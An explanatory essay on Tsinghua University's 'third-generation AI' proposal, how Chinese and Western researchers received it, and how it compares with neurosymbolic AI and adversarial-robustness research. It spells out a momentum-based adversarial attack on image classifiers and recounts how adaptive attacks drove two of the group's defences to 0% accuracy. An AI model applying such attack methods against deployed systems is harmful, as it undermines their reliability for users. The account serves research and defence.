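# How Tsinghua's third-generation AI agenda was received and how it compares with Western AI safety research

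## What the Tsinghua authors mean by third-generation AI

Zhang Bo, Zhu Jun and Su Hang, computer scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing, use the term "third-generation artificial intelligence" for a kind of AI that does not exist yet. It would combine symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit symbols and rules, and deep learning, which learns from data with many-layered neural networks. They call these older approaches the first and second generations. They argue that neither can reach human intelligence alone, and that the combination would be robust and explainable. A robust system keeps behaving correctly when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or chosen by an attacker. A system is explainable to the degree that people can understand why it gave a particular output.

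The authors also expect the combination to be safe. Western research on AI safety includes ordinary reliability, but much of it deals with loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. How close the Tsinghua agenda comes to that concern depends on what its authors mean by their terms. *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence"; Zhang, Zhu and Su, 2020) explains these terms at length.

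### The authors and the history of the idea

Zhang, born in 1935, is the senior author. Du (2024), in a feature for the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, describes him as one of the first scientists in China to study AI, in 1978. He spent 1980 to 1982 as a visiting AI researcher at the University of Illinois, according to Tsinghua University's *张钹院士简介*, an official biography. He has worked in both of the traditions he wants to bring together. The research fields on Tsinghua University's profile page *Bo ZHANG* include heuristic search and robot planning, which come from the symbolic tradition, as well as neural networks. He headed Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence when the 2020 paper came out. Zhu, born in 1983, specialises in statistical machine learning and had by then been publishing with Zhang for more than a decade. Su, born in 1985, works on computer vision and on robust and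 interpretable algorithms. Many of the experiments in the paper come from their group.

A news portal dates the idea to 2015, which may be a fair date for the conversations behind it, though the written record begins in 2017. Zhang said in 2019 that Tsinghua researchers had been discussing the future of AI since 2014, and according to the 2020 paper, researchers were already finding defects in deep learning that year. The earliest article by Zhang on the subject that the paper cites is a three-page piece from 2017 on "artificial intelligence in the post-deep learning era", published in the newsletter of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. The paper cites it to explain that explainability is difficult because machines work with numerical features while people work with meanings, and the gap between the two is hard to cross.

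The name was in public use by May 2019, when Zhang opened a Center for Fundamental Theories within the institute, with Zhu as its director. Xinhua's *Chinese university aims to bring trust, resilience to next-generation AI* (2019) reported that Tsinghua would put more effort into the underlying theory of third-generation AI, to make AI easier to trust and to stop "abuse and malicious behavior of AI models". Zhang named explainability and robustness as the weak points of the second generation. In September the institute presented another centre, for big data intelligence, to bring together data science, cognitive science and social science, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Tsinghua University Unveils Research Center on Big Data Intelligence* (2019).

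The Chinese paper followed in September 2020, in an issue marking 70 years of the journal *Science China*. The English version, *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Zhu and Su, 2023), keeps the thesis and adds seven works on adversarial attacks and defences to the reference list. The 2020 abstract calls for "safe, trustworthy, reliable, and extensible" technology, but the 2023 abstract omits "trustworthy".

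### Three generations, defined by their ingredients

Zhang and colleagues define each generation by what its builders put into it.

| Generation | Ingredients | The authors' example |
|---|---|---|
| First (symbolic AI) | knowledge, algorithms, computing power | Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Second (deep learning) | data, algorithms, computing power | AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 |
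| Third | knowledge, data, algorithms, computing power | none yet |

The difference between knowledge and data is easiest to see in chess and Go. Deep Blue's builders put human expertise into the program by hand. They distilled rules of play from 700,000 games between chess masters and tuned some 6,000 parameters of its scoring function while masters played against it. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, learned from on the order of 100 million games it played against itself. By comparison, people have played perhaps 30 million useful games in the whole history of Go.

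Each approach has a strength that the other lacks. Symbols can be combined into larger wholes, and a person can follow a chain of reasoning built from them. But symbolic AI has only solved problems with fixed rules and complete information, and people have to enter most of the knowledge by hand. The Tsinghua authors compare building a usable store of common sense to the Manhattan Project. Deep learning doesn't need this manual work. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, error rates fell from about 50% in 2011 to 3.57% in 2015, below the human rate of 5.1%. In an interview with Zhou of the Shanghai outlet Kankanews, around the time of the 2020 World AI Conference, Zhang argued for a third generation on the grounds that human intelligence comes mainly from knowledge, while deep learning runs mainly on data.

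### How a picture of the Alps becomes a dog

The Tsinghua authors' main evidence against deep learning is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. They start with a photograph of the Alps, which the image-recognition network Inception v3 classifies correctly with 94.39% confidence. After ten steps of an attack, the photograph looks the same to a person, but the network labels it "dog" with 99.99% confidence.

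The attack comes from the same group. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, with Su and Zhu among the co-authors, define the attacker's task as finding a picture $x^*$ that stays within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the original $x$ but no longer gets the correct label $y$. Their method repeats two operations:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x^*_t, y) \rVert_1}$$

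$$x^*_{t+1} = x^*_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Here $J$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Its gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss fastest. The top line adds this gradient, scaled to a standard size, to a running total $g$ of earlier gradients, which the factor $\mu$ gradually discounts. The bottom line moves every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of the total. With $T$ steps, the attacker sets $\alpha = \epsilon/T$ so no pixel can change by more than $\epsilon$. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's parameters, whereas the attacker raises it by changing only the picture. The rule pushes the network away from the right answer without aiming for a particular wrong one, such as "dog".

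The running total is the "momentum" of the title. Without it, an attack tends to settle on changes that fool only one network. Pictures that Dong and colleagues prepared against Inception v3 fooled that network every time, with or without momentum. They fooled Inception v4 48.8% of the time with momentum and 22.8% without. Against three networks that had already trained on adversarial examples, the success rate with momentum was between 7.8% and 15.2%. The Alps picture thus shows what an attacker can do with full access to the model, while an attack without that access is weaker but can still do harm.

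Zhang and colleagues look for the cause in learning theory. Training selects, from all the functions a network could represent, the one with the smallest average error on the data:

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f_\theta} \mathbb{E}_D\,[\,l(f_\theta(x), y)\,]$$

This function approaches the true relation between inputs and labels if three assumptions hold: the choice of loss and network does not depend on the data, the number of samples grows without limit, and the samples are complete and free of noise. Real measurements are always incomplete and noisy, so in practice the function is not guaranteed to approach the true relation.

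They add a further cause, the "black box" character of deep learning, and give an example from the network VGG-16. They found a single neuron that responded most strongly to a small patch of a bird's head, and the network relied on that patch to recognise birds. Doctored pictures of people, beer bottles and horses that contained a similar patch activated the same neuron, and the network labelled them "bird". They conclude that deep learning picks up recurring local fragments but seldom the parts that carry meaning.

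### The three models

Their remedy is to bring in meaning, and they describe two designs for doing so and a third that merges them. They use a dog to explain one of the designs, but the same example can illustrate all three. Suppose a system receives a photograph of a dog and has to identify the animal.

In the **dual-space model**, perception runs on vectors (lists of numbers), reasoning runs on symbols, and the two are linked:

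1. A neural network turns the pixels into a vector of features.
2. Knowledge guides the system in "raising" those features into symbols for meaningful parts, such as legs, head and tail.
3. The parts combine into the symbol "dog".
4. A reasoning component applies what it holds about dogs, for instance that they are animals.

The authors care most about the raising step. In older symbolic systems a programmer decided what "dog" stood for, and they call this kind of meaning "parasitic". A symbol the machine built from its own perception would have "intrinsic" meaning. Some concepts, like eating and sleeping, can't be learned from the senses alone, so the authors turn to reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from its surroundings by trial and error. They model the reasoning component on Watson, the IBM system that won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson drew on text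 equivalent to 200 million printed pages, found about 100 candidate answers to each question, and ranked them by the evidence for each.

The raising step was also the least finished part of the design. One of the group's networks, trained on pictures with simple backgrounds, developed neurons that responded to the outline of a whole face, car, elephant or bird. But it could not separate a whole from its parts, so it could not yet pick out the legs, head and tail that the dog example depends on.

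The **single-space model** keeps all processing inside neural networks, which makes full use of fast computers. Here it is the knowledge that has to change form. A technique called word embedding assigns each word a vector $v$, and adjusts the vectors until they predict which words $c$ appear near a given word $w$:

$$p(c \mid w) = \frac{e^{v_c \cdot v_w}}{\sum_{c'} e^{v_{c'} \cdot v_w}}$$

Words with similar meanings have similar vectors, so the vector for "dog" is close to the one for "puppy". The Tsinghua authors call the result a quasi-semantic space, because the vectors keep some of the words' meaning but lose much of it. The system also turns the photograph into a vector, compares it with the vectors for "dog", "cat" and "horse", and gives the nearest as its answer, all without handling any symbols. The authors would improve the system with Bayesian methods, which let a network start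 from prior knowledge and estimate how uncertain its conclusions are.

They tried this design on textbook questions. One example combined a picture with an essay on plate tectonics and asked how many types of layer lie below the continental crust, with 1, 2 and 3 as the options. The system merged the vectors for the question, essay and picture and chose 2, the option nearest the result. They concede that, on the task as a whole, the system did only slightly better than random guessing on multiple-choice questions.

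The **triple-space model** links spaces of features, quasi-semantic vectors and symbols, and information travels between them in both directions. On the way up, the features of a photograph of a dog become a vector near the word "dog" and then the symbol itself. On the way down, the symbol and the knowledge that dogs have tails become vectors, which can direct attention to the part of the picture where a tail should be. The paper presents this model in a diagram and a short discussion at the end, and reports no experiment on it.

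The authors acknowledge that they recommend pursuing the dual-space and single-space models at the same time partly as a hedge, since either may stall. The dual-space model imitates the brain, but scientists understand little of how the brain works, and the authors cannot say whether meanings that a machine acquires would match human ones, or whether such a machine could be conscious. The single-space model has what they regard as fundamental faults of deep learning, and they do not know how far better algorithms can repair them.

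### The argument for safety

Put in order, the reasoning of Zhang and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Deep learning learns recurring local patterns that have no clear meaning.
2. This makes it fragile, because an attacker can alter or imitate the patterns, and opaque, because people do not think in such patterns.
3. Knowledge, in the form of symbols grounded in perception, supplies the missing meaning.
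4. A system that combines knowledge with data will therefore be robust and explainable.
5. AI built on a robust and explainable theory can be safe, trustworthy, reliable and extensible.

The evidence gets weaker as the argument proceeds. The bird neuron supports the claim about local patterns, though it is one neuron in one network. The Alps picture shows that deep learning is fragile, but not that a lack of meaning is the reason. Dong and colleagues don't mention meaning when they explain why attacks carry over from one network to another. They say that different models learn similar boundaries between categories, so a picture that crosses one model's boundary tends to cross the others. The claim that knowledge will cure the fragility is a forecast, since the Tsinghua authors write that the dual-space model would make machines explainable and robust if someone managed to build it.

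They argue least for the last step, which depends heavily on what they mean by *anquan* (安全), a Chinese word that covers both safety and security. The English abstract of 2020 translates it as "safe", but the body of the paper describes a lack of *anquan* in terms of attacks. They ask why deep learning is so easy to attack and deceive and so lacking in *anquan*, and they call adversarial attacks a serious *anquan* hazard. Zhang also linked the word to attacks when he told Zhou that deep learning was very unsafe, very easily deceived and very easily attacked. English-speaking engineers would call most of this security. Safety follows from robustness almost by definition if "safe" means hard to attack. But if it means that the system does no serious harm, the step needs an argument that they do not give, since a system can dependably carry out a harmful function and explain every output.

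## Who took up the idea in China and abroad

Few other researchers or companies adopted all three parts of the Tsinghua proposal: the name "third-generation AI", the technical programme of joining knowledge to neural networks, and the argument that robust and explainable AI will be safe. The name and the safety argument were taken up most clearly at Zhang's own university and at a company where he is chief scientist. The list of four ingredients spread more widely, though people often used it without mentioning him.

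### The name

Tang Jie, another computer scientist at Tsinghua, used the name "third-generation AI" in print eight months before Zhang, Zhu and Su published their 2020 paper. In *On the next decade of artificial intelligence*, published that January, Tang (2020) opened his forecast for the coming ten years with third-generation AI and credited Zhang for it. Tang dates the first version of the idea to 2015 and its formal public launch to the end of 2018. In his account, the framework had two routes, one through AI inspired by brain science and the other through methods that fuse data with knowledge.

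Tang's *大模型时代的认知智能* ("Cognitive intelligence in the era of large models"), a set of lecture slides from about 2023, reuses a 2019 slide that divides AI into three generations. The slide also names DARPA, the American defence research agency, and its AI Next programme, so Tang may have had more than one source for the scheme.

Tang also founded Zhipu, a language-model company that grew out of research at Tsinghua in 2019. In January 2026 Zhipu and the university co-hosted AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Tang gave the first keynote and Zhang the closing remarks. Tang described a design for AI that his team had drawn up in 2020. Although he has credited Zhang with the third generation, he traced this design to human cognition and did not credit Zhang.

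### The technical programme

That design rests on dual-process theory in psychology, which divides human thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and logical. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, argued at a conference in 2019 that deep learning had so far mainly handled System 1 tasks and should now take on System 2. Tang wrote that this supported Zhang's vision, and that his own group had been doing similar work in parallel since early 2018. Zhang and Bengio agreed about what was missing, but Bengio wanted to achieve System 2 reasoning with deep learning itself, while Zhang's dual-space model uses symbols for reasoning.

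Tang's group had already built a system on these lines, the "cognitive graph", for questions that need several facts from different texts. One question in Tang's slides asks who directed a film from a given year with scenes shot at the Quality Cafe in Los Angeles. The system works roughly like this:

1. System 1, a language model called BERT, reads a passage about the café and picks out names to follow up, here the films *Old School* and *Gone in 60 Seconds*.
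2. It reads about each film and finds two candidate answers, the directors Todd Phillips and Dominic Sena.
3. The names become points in a graph. System 2, a neural network that operates on graphs, passes information along the links and chooses Phillips.

This comes fairly close to what Zhang's group wanted, since a person can follow the path from café to film to director. The system still uses vectors to choose between the candidates, though, and Tang conceded that it was weak at reasoning. He thought real progress would need a store of common-sense knowledge on the scale of trillions.

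His laboratory took a different approach. In the summit transcript in Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026), Tang recalls that by 2019 the lab was known internationally for graph neural networks and knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between named things. It paused both and moved almost everyone to large models. The 2020 design had a System 1, a System 2 and a module for self-learning, which Tang compared to how the brain consolidates memories during sleep. As he now describes it, System 1 is a large model that handles common questions by matching patterns. System 2 consists of techniques such as chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. All of this can run inside a neural network, so by the Tsinghua agenda's definitions it is at most a single-space model, and arguably just a bigger version of the second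 generation.

The four ingredients (knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power) also appear outside the third-generation agenda. *人工智能学科体系的构建与探讨* (Cai Zixing and Cai Yufeng, 2024), a Chinese article on how to organise AI as an academic discipline, lists the same four as the technical elements of the whole field, past and present. Zhang, Zhu and Su instead use them to define a kind of AI that nobody has built.

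Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, a handbook chapter from California, also changes the numbering. Xu divides the history of AI into three waves. The third, which began in the 2010s, is deep learning, which the Tsinghua authors place in their second generation. Much like them, Xu considers deep learning fragile, hard to interpret and short on robustness, and calls for a "dual drive" of data and knowledge that uses all four ingredients. For this, Xu cites two works from 2023 and 2024 rather than Zhang. Indirect influence is still plausible, because Xu also uses Deep Blue as the example of knowledge-based AI and expects knowledge to fix the same faults, although the list is generic enough that anyone could arrive at it independently.

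### The safety argument

RealAI, a Beijing company that sells technology for protecting AI systems, makes the most direct use of the safety argument. On an undated page for the World Internet Conference, China Daily presented RealAI's "Safe, Reliable, and Controllable" AI platform as infrastructure based on Zhang's third-generation theory, which it described as a response to "AI's increasingly severe security problems". Tsinghua gave technical support, and the customers were in government, finance, industry and critical infrastructure.

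Zhang is RealAI's chief scientist, which gives him a reason to stress safety and security problems, as Logogram's 2026 Substack essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out. The problems are still real, since researchers without a stake in the company can reproduce adversarial examples. But his role makes the platform weak evidence of independent support for the theory.

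The platform also covers only part of the theory. Its main functions are attack and defence of AI models, privacy computing (computing on data without exposing them) and deepfake detection. The attack and defence functions continue the Tsinghua group's work on adversarial examples. None of these functions requires a machine that forms its own symbols or reasons with knowledge, and no such machine appears in the product description. RealAI took the name and the concern about attackers, and built a security product that works with existing deep learning.

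Tang restated the safety argument as a set of goals. In his 2020 article, he lists Zhang's aims but does not argue that robust and explainable theory will produce safe technology. The slides from about 2023 include similar aims in a ten-year plan. Tang wanted to match OpenAI within a year, to be working on trustworthy, reliable, safe and explainable output within three, and to reach general AI in ten, including machines with a rudimentary consciousness. Safety in this plan is a quality of the model's output, and the plan does not cover how people would keep control of the machines it aims to produce by the tenth year.

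### Zhang on large language models

Language models do not fit neatly into the three-generation scheme. They learn from huge amounts of data, which would place them in the second generation, but they do things that Zhang had not expected from it. At the World AI Conference in July 2023, he called ChatGPT a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the breadth of human abilities. According to *Wenhui Daily* (2023), he said this because ChatGPT behaved much like a person in conversation and could handle many tasks in any field, while the first two generations had managed only single tasks in limited fields.

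A year earlier, Zhang had asked ChatGPT, then still in the laboratory, for the words of Tsinghua's school song, and it made them up. He typed in the correct words, but it still invented them when he asked again on later occasions. Zhang concluded that these models give unpredictable results and do not learn from correction, and that researchers must first understand how they work inside. This repeats the earlier complaint about opacity, but in the remarks the newspaper reported, he no longer offered symbols as the solution.

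Zhang gave his fullest account at AGI-Next. In Wallstreetcn's transcript, he says that language models, like the word embeddings in his single-space model, define a word by its neighbours. He says that with enough data and long enough texts, the vectors come close to the real relations between meanings. He also concedes that models can understand and reflect on their own thinking to some extent, and says researchers have already observed this.

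His objection is that the result remains an approximation however large the model grows, because neighbouring words are an incomplete definition of meaning and science has no complete one. He names five deficiencies that follow:

- reference, the link between words and things
- true knowledge and causality
- pragmatics, the way meaning depends on the situation of speakers
- words with several meanings, and contexts that change
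- closed-loop behaviour, in which a system adjusts to the results of its own actions

This is essentially the 2020 criticism of "quasi-semantic" vectors, applied to far stronger systems. The argument is about definitions, and Zhang names no task that a larger model must fail. A model could keep improving at everything people ask of it while its definition of meaning stayed incomplete.

Zhang then proposed a testable definition of AGI. He rejected Elon Musk's, which he described as machines doing more than 70% of human tasks at or above human level, because nobody can say what reaching human level means. His own has five requirements: understanding across text, images and other media that stays consistent in space and time; controllable learning during use; long-term planning and verifiable reasoning; reflection that can be calibrated against evidence; and strong generalisation across tasks.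 Several of these concern reliability as much as ability. He said current work already aimed at them, using methods such as retrieving evidence and aligning models with structured knowledge.

The third generation was supposed to restore structured knowledge, so Zhang could have claimed this work for his own scheme. But he didn't use the label in his talk, and he has called language models a step towards AGI without calling them a step towards the third generation. Later in the talk, he questioned whether machines must align with humans at all, since humans can be greedy and deceitful, and said that governance should apply chiefly to the people who develop and use AI.

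### Attention abroad

Many Chinese scientists share Zhang's doubts about language models, and foreign analysts have noticed these doubts mostly through people other than Zhang. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined Chinese scientists' criticisms of these models as a path to general AI and how China is dealing with the shortcomings. They collected public statements by leading scientists, then looked for matching research. A database search for papers since 2021 on both language models and general AI produced 35 documents, and web searches produced another 43. The lead analyst dismissed 15 as off topic, and a subject expert read the remaining 63 and picked 24 as examples.

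In January 2025, Hannas and colleagues found "a high degree of skepticism" that language models could reach general AI by themselves. The 24 papers show that leading Chinese institutions work on the models' weaknesses, but because they were chosen as examples, they can't show how common such work is. Part of the case is also now dated. Hannas and colleagues wrote that language models lacked any core reasoning engine, but a year later Tang said at AGI-Next that models were approaching gold-medal level in Olympiad problems.

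The main text of the study profiles Tang but does not mention Zhang Bo. The search was unlikely to find the Tsinghua proposal, because the Chinese paper is too early to cover it and neither version is about language models. However, Zhang Yaqin, who heads a different Tsinghua institute, has a very similar technical programme in mind. He wants to combine large generative models with knowledge graphs and first principles about the physical world. Hannas and colleagues compare this to the views of Ben Goertzel, a Western AI researcher, so people may have reached the same idea separately.

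The government plans they quote also call for alternatives. Beijing's May 2023 plan includes work on embodied AI, which learns by acting in an environment, and on brain-like AI. None of the quoted passages mentions a third generation. But Zhang and colleagues did receive state support. They acknowledge that the National Natural Science Foundation of China funded their 2020 paper through a grant for international cooperation.

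Hannas and colleagues add a political sense to *anquan* ("safety"). They suggest that the Chinese government worried early about language models partly because their output is hard to censor. The safety proposal they discuss at length comes from Zhu Songchun of Peking University, who wants to build values into AI from the start.

Logogram discusses Zhang directly, as one of three Chinese scientists who have been outspoken about safety but have had less Western coverage than some others. According to the essay, the first generation of AI was rigid and limited, the second lacks robustness, controllability and explainability, and the third must fix these safety defects through a "Hegelian synthesis". The phrase refers to the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel's idea that two opposed positions can give way to a third that keeps what is sound in both. It suits the 2020 paper, which treats symbolic AI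 and deep learning as rival, one-sided pictures of the mind. But in the paper, the synthesis is also meant to reach human intelligence, so Logogram's summary makes the agenda look more like a safety programme than it was.

Logogram finds the three scientists' views broadly reasonable but sometimes fuzzy, and suspects that they have not faced much hard debate. Zhang's proposal, at least, has received little debate abroad. Logogram covers the three generations of AI in a few sentences and does not examine the dual-space model. ChinaTalk translated the end of Zhang's AGI-Next talk into English but left out his analysis of language models, the part closest to the 2020 paper.

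## Comparison with neurosymbolic AI and with robustness and explainability research

When the Tsinghua paper appeared, researchers outside China had been combining neural networks with symbols for about two decades, in a field they call neurosymbolic AI. *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, 2020) describes the field's aim as combining robust learning in neural networks with reasoning and explainability through symbols. Its criticisms of deep learning largely match those from Tsinghua: attackers can fool it, people cannot explain its outputs, and it needs too much data and computing power.

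Neurosymbolic AI researchers distinguish between two basic ways to represent a concept. A symbol such as "dog" is an identifier that stands for one thing, while a neural network spreads the concept over a vector of numbers. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb argue that the two have complementary strengths. A network can learn "some dogs are brown" from one brown dog, but in theory it would have to see every dog to learn "all dogs are animals". Logical systems handle general rules easily but have more difficulty reasoning from statements that something exists.

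### Where the Tsinghua models fit

Henry Kautz, an American computer scientist, sorted neurosymbolic systems into six types in a talk in early 2020. The table follows d'Avila Garcez and Lamb's account of these types and adds the nearest Tsinghua idea for each.

| Type | How networks and symbols combine | Example | Nearest Tsinghua idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A network takes in symbols and puts out symbols | machine translation | single-space model |
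| 2 | A network works loosely with a symbolic problem solver | AlphaGo | none |
| 3 | A network and a symbolic system do different tasks and exchange results | a network finds objects, a symbolic program answers questions about them | dual-space model |
| 4 | Symbolic knowledge goes into the training data | networks trained on symbolic mathematics | none |
| 5 | Logical rules become penalties during training | Logic Tensor Networks | knowledge-based penalties in the single-space model |
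| 6 | A network does full symbolic reasoning internally | none complete in 2020 | the long-term aim of both models |

The dual-space model is closest to Type 3, since a neural network handles perception and a symbolic component handles reasoning. But the model also needs knowledge to guide perception, and the Tsinghua researchers want the two parts to merge as seamlessly as they do in the brain, so their goal is closer to Type 6.

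The single-space model covers several types. The group's system for textbook questions is Type 1, which is ordinary deep learning with words at both ends. Other work by the group resembles Type 5. To make features easier to understand, Zhang and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training loss, which in simplified form gives

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda\, L_I(\varphi(x), s)$$

The first term penalises wrong answers, and the second penalises features $\varphi(x)$ that stray from topics $s$ that people can understand, which the system takes from accompanying text. Logic Tensor Networks similarly penalise violations of logical rules. Suppose the rule is "every dog is an animal" and a network scores a picture 0.9 for "dog" and 0.3 for "animal". One common formula gives the rule a truth value of 1 − 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.4, and training pushes that value towards 1. The penalty discourages violations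 but does not guarantee that the network will follow the rule.

Kautz's types classify systems by how they combine symbols with neural networks, whereas the Tsinghua authors care most about where symbols get their meaning. A system whose programmer defined "dog" and one that formed the concept from its own perception could both be Type 3. The taxonomy also counts AlphaGo as a hybrid because it combines a neural network with symbolic search, but the Tsinghua authors use it as their main example of the second generation, which is based on deep learning.

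### Marcus's version

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, made the best-known Western case for a similar programme seven months before the Chinese paper. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) called for hybrid architectures, large stores of partly abstract and causal knowledge, reasoning, and internal models of the world that a system updates as events unfold.

Marcus's evidence concerns unfamiliar inputs more than deliberate attacks. In one experiment, a simple network learned to copy binary numbers from examples that were all even, and so ended in 0. It copied new even numbers correctly, but when given 1111 it typically answered 1110, because the last digit had always been 0 in training. A person would see the rule "repeat the input" after a few examples. Marcus also quoted GPT-2, a language model from 2019, continuing a story in which two of six frogs leave and three join. It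 gave the total as seventeen. Current models handle such questions easily, so this example is no longer evidence against deep learning in general.

Marcus wanted AI that people could rely on as they would on an ordinary adult, which he called a more modest goal than general or superhuman intelligence. The Tsinghua authors hoped to reach human-like intelligence by the same route. Marcus was also more careful about safety, writing in a footnote that reliability does not guarantee trustworthiness, which also takes good values and good engineering. The Tsinghua paper has no equivalent caveat.

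### DARPA's third wave

DARPA was using a three-part history of AI by 2017. John Launchbury, then one of its office directors, divided the field into waves of handcrafted knowledge, statistical learning and "contextual adaptation". *Neuro-symbolic AI*, a lecture announcement from the IEEE Systems Council, uses nearly the same list and presents neurosymbolic AI as a promising route to the third wave. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) is even closer to the Tsinghua scheme, with a knowledge-based wave, a data-driven wave and a neurosymbolic wave.

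DARPA and the Tsinghua researchers both hold that hand-written rules cope badly with the real world and that statistical learning is opaque and easy to fool. But DARPA defined its third wave by what systems would be able to do, while the Tsinghua researchers define their third generation by its components. DARPA also treated opacity and vulnerability to deception as separate research problems. Its Explainable AI programme, which began in 2017, sought models that users could understand and appropriately trust. Its programme on Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, announced in 2019, sought defences against broad classes of attack. Neither programme depended on combining symbolic methods with neural networks, whereas the Tsinghua researchers expect that combination to make AI both explainable and robust.

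DARPA's scheme was public early enough to have influenced Zhang's, but there is little evidence that it did. Zhang's colleague Tang Jie knew of both, since his 2019 slide lists DARPA's AI Next programme beside the three generations. The Chinese and English papers cite nothing from DARPA, d'Avila Garcez, Kautz or Marcus, though they do cite older Western work on how symbols acquire meaning and on learning logical rules from examples. The agenda was therefore influenced by Western symbolic AI, but there is no documented influence from the campaigns it most resembles.

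### Does missing meaning cause fragility?

The Tsinghua researchers blame adversarial examples on networks that learn from incomplete, noisy data and pick up recurring patterns without meaning. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) instead traces the problem to "non-robust features", patterns that predict the right label well but that a tiny change to the picture can reverse.

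Take a task with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and let a feature $f$ assign a number to each picture $x$. The feature is useful if its sign tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker makes the most damaging change $\delta$ that the rules allow:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

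A non-robust feature is useful for prediction, but small changes to the input can make it unreliable. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, including fragile ones.

To show that such features are real, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures slightly until a network misread them, for instance taking a dog for a cat. They labelled each altered picture with the network's mistaken answer and trained a new network on many such pictures. The labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network recognised unaltered pictures far better than chance. It could only have learned this from the tiny alterations, so the ones that made a dog register as a cat must contain something that is true of real cats.

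This undercuts part of the Tsinghua explanation. If fragile patterns hold in real data, a network could remain fragile however much clean data it learned from. The patterns may also be meaningless only to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that human eyesight may be too coarse to pick them up, or that people cannot grasp features spread across a whole image. It also describes an experiment where people guessed, well above chance, which label a computer would give to most of the adversarial pictures they saw.

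Preetum Nakkiran replied in the journal *Distill* in 2019 that some adversarial examples are bugs, because attackers can also construct ones that contain no useful features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to networks storing more features than they have neurons. The features have to overlap, so a small change can disturb many of them at once.

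A weaker version of the Tsinghua premise still holds. Networks do rely on patterns that people do not use, and human knowledge is one possible way to steer them towards other patterns, though it may not be necessary. Adversarial training is a direct alternative that trains the network on attacked pictures with their correct labels. The network learns which changes to ignore without being given a description of what a dog is.

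### Two defences and how they failed

The Tsinghua paper presents two of the group's own defences. Neither uses symbols.

One is a denoiser, a network that cleans a picture before the classifier sees it. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first trained a denoiser to make the cleaned picture $\hat{x}$ match the original $x$ pixel by pixel. It removed much of the noise, but the classifier amplified what was left from layer to layer. On attacks aimed at the classifier, accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 20.0%. They then trained the denoiser to match the classifier's own responses near its top layer, written $f_l$:

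$$L = \lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \rVert$$

Accuracy on the same attacks rose to 75.2%, close to the 76.7% that the undefended classifier reached on clean pictures. The cleaned pictures contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones, because the denoiser had learned to add changes that counteracted the attack. The group's entry beat 106 other teams to win a 2017 competition organised by Google Brain.

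These attacks, however, did not account for the denoiser, as Liao and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote. Four months later, Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, treated the denoiser and classifier as one network and ran a standard attack through both. Changing each pixel by at most 4 out of 255 brightness levels reduced accuracy to 0%. They could also make the system give whichever wrong label they chose in every case.

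The other defence is an ensemble, several networks that vote by averaging their predictions. An attack that fools one network often fools others like it. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, therefore trained the networks to agree on the right label but disagree about the wrong ones. For a picture of a dog, one network's second choice might be "cat" and another's "horse", so a push towards "cat" should not fool both. The training rewards

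$$\alpha\, H(F) + \beta \log \det(M^{\top} M)$$

Each column of $M$ holds one network's scores for the wrong labels, scaled to length one. The determinant measures how much the columns differ in direction, and reaches its maximum of 1 when they are at right angles to each other. $H(F)$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is higher when the ensemble is less certain. Pang and colleagues proved that the diversity term has no effect without this entropy term, because the networks can then become completely certain of the right label, leaving nothing on the wrong labels to diversify.

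Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested the ensemble on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Pang and colleagues had reported 48.4% accuracy under attack, but their attacks of this kind took only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack in stages:

| Attack | Accuracy of the ensemble |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
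| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per picture | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining pictures | 5% |
| Repeated attempts with that attack | 0% |

They broke thirteen defences in all, including two more by Pang and Zhu. One changed the training loss, and its accuracy fell below 0.5%. The other averaged a network's answers over blends of the input with other images. Its reported accuracy of about 57% fell to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% the same network reached without blending. The network had been adversarially trained, which accounted for nearly all the remaining robustness.

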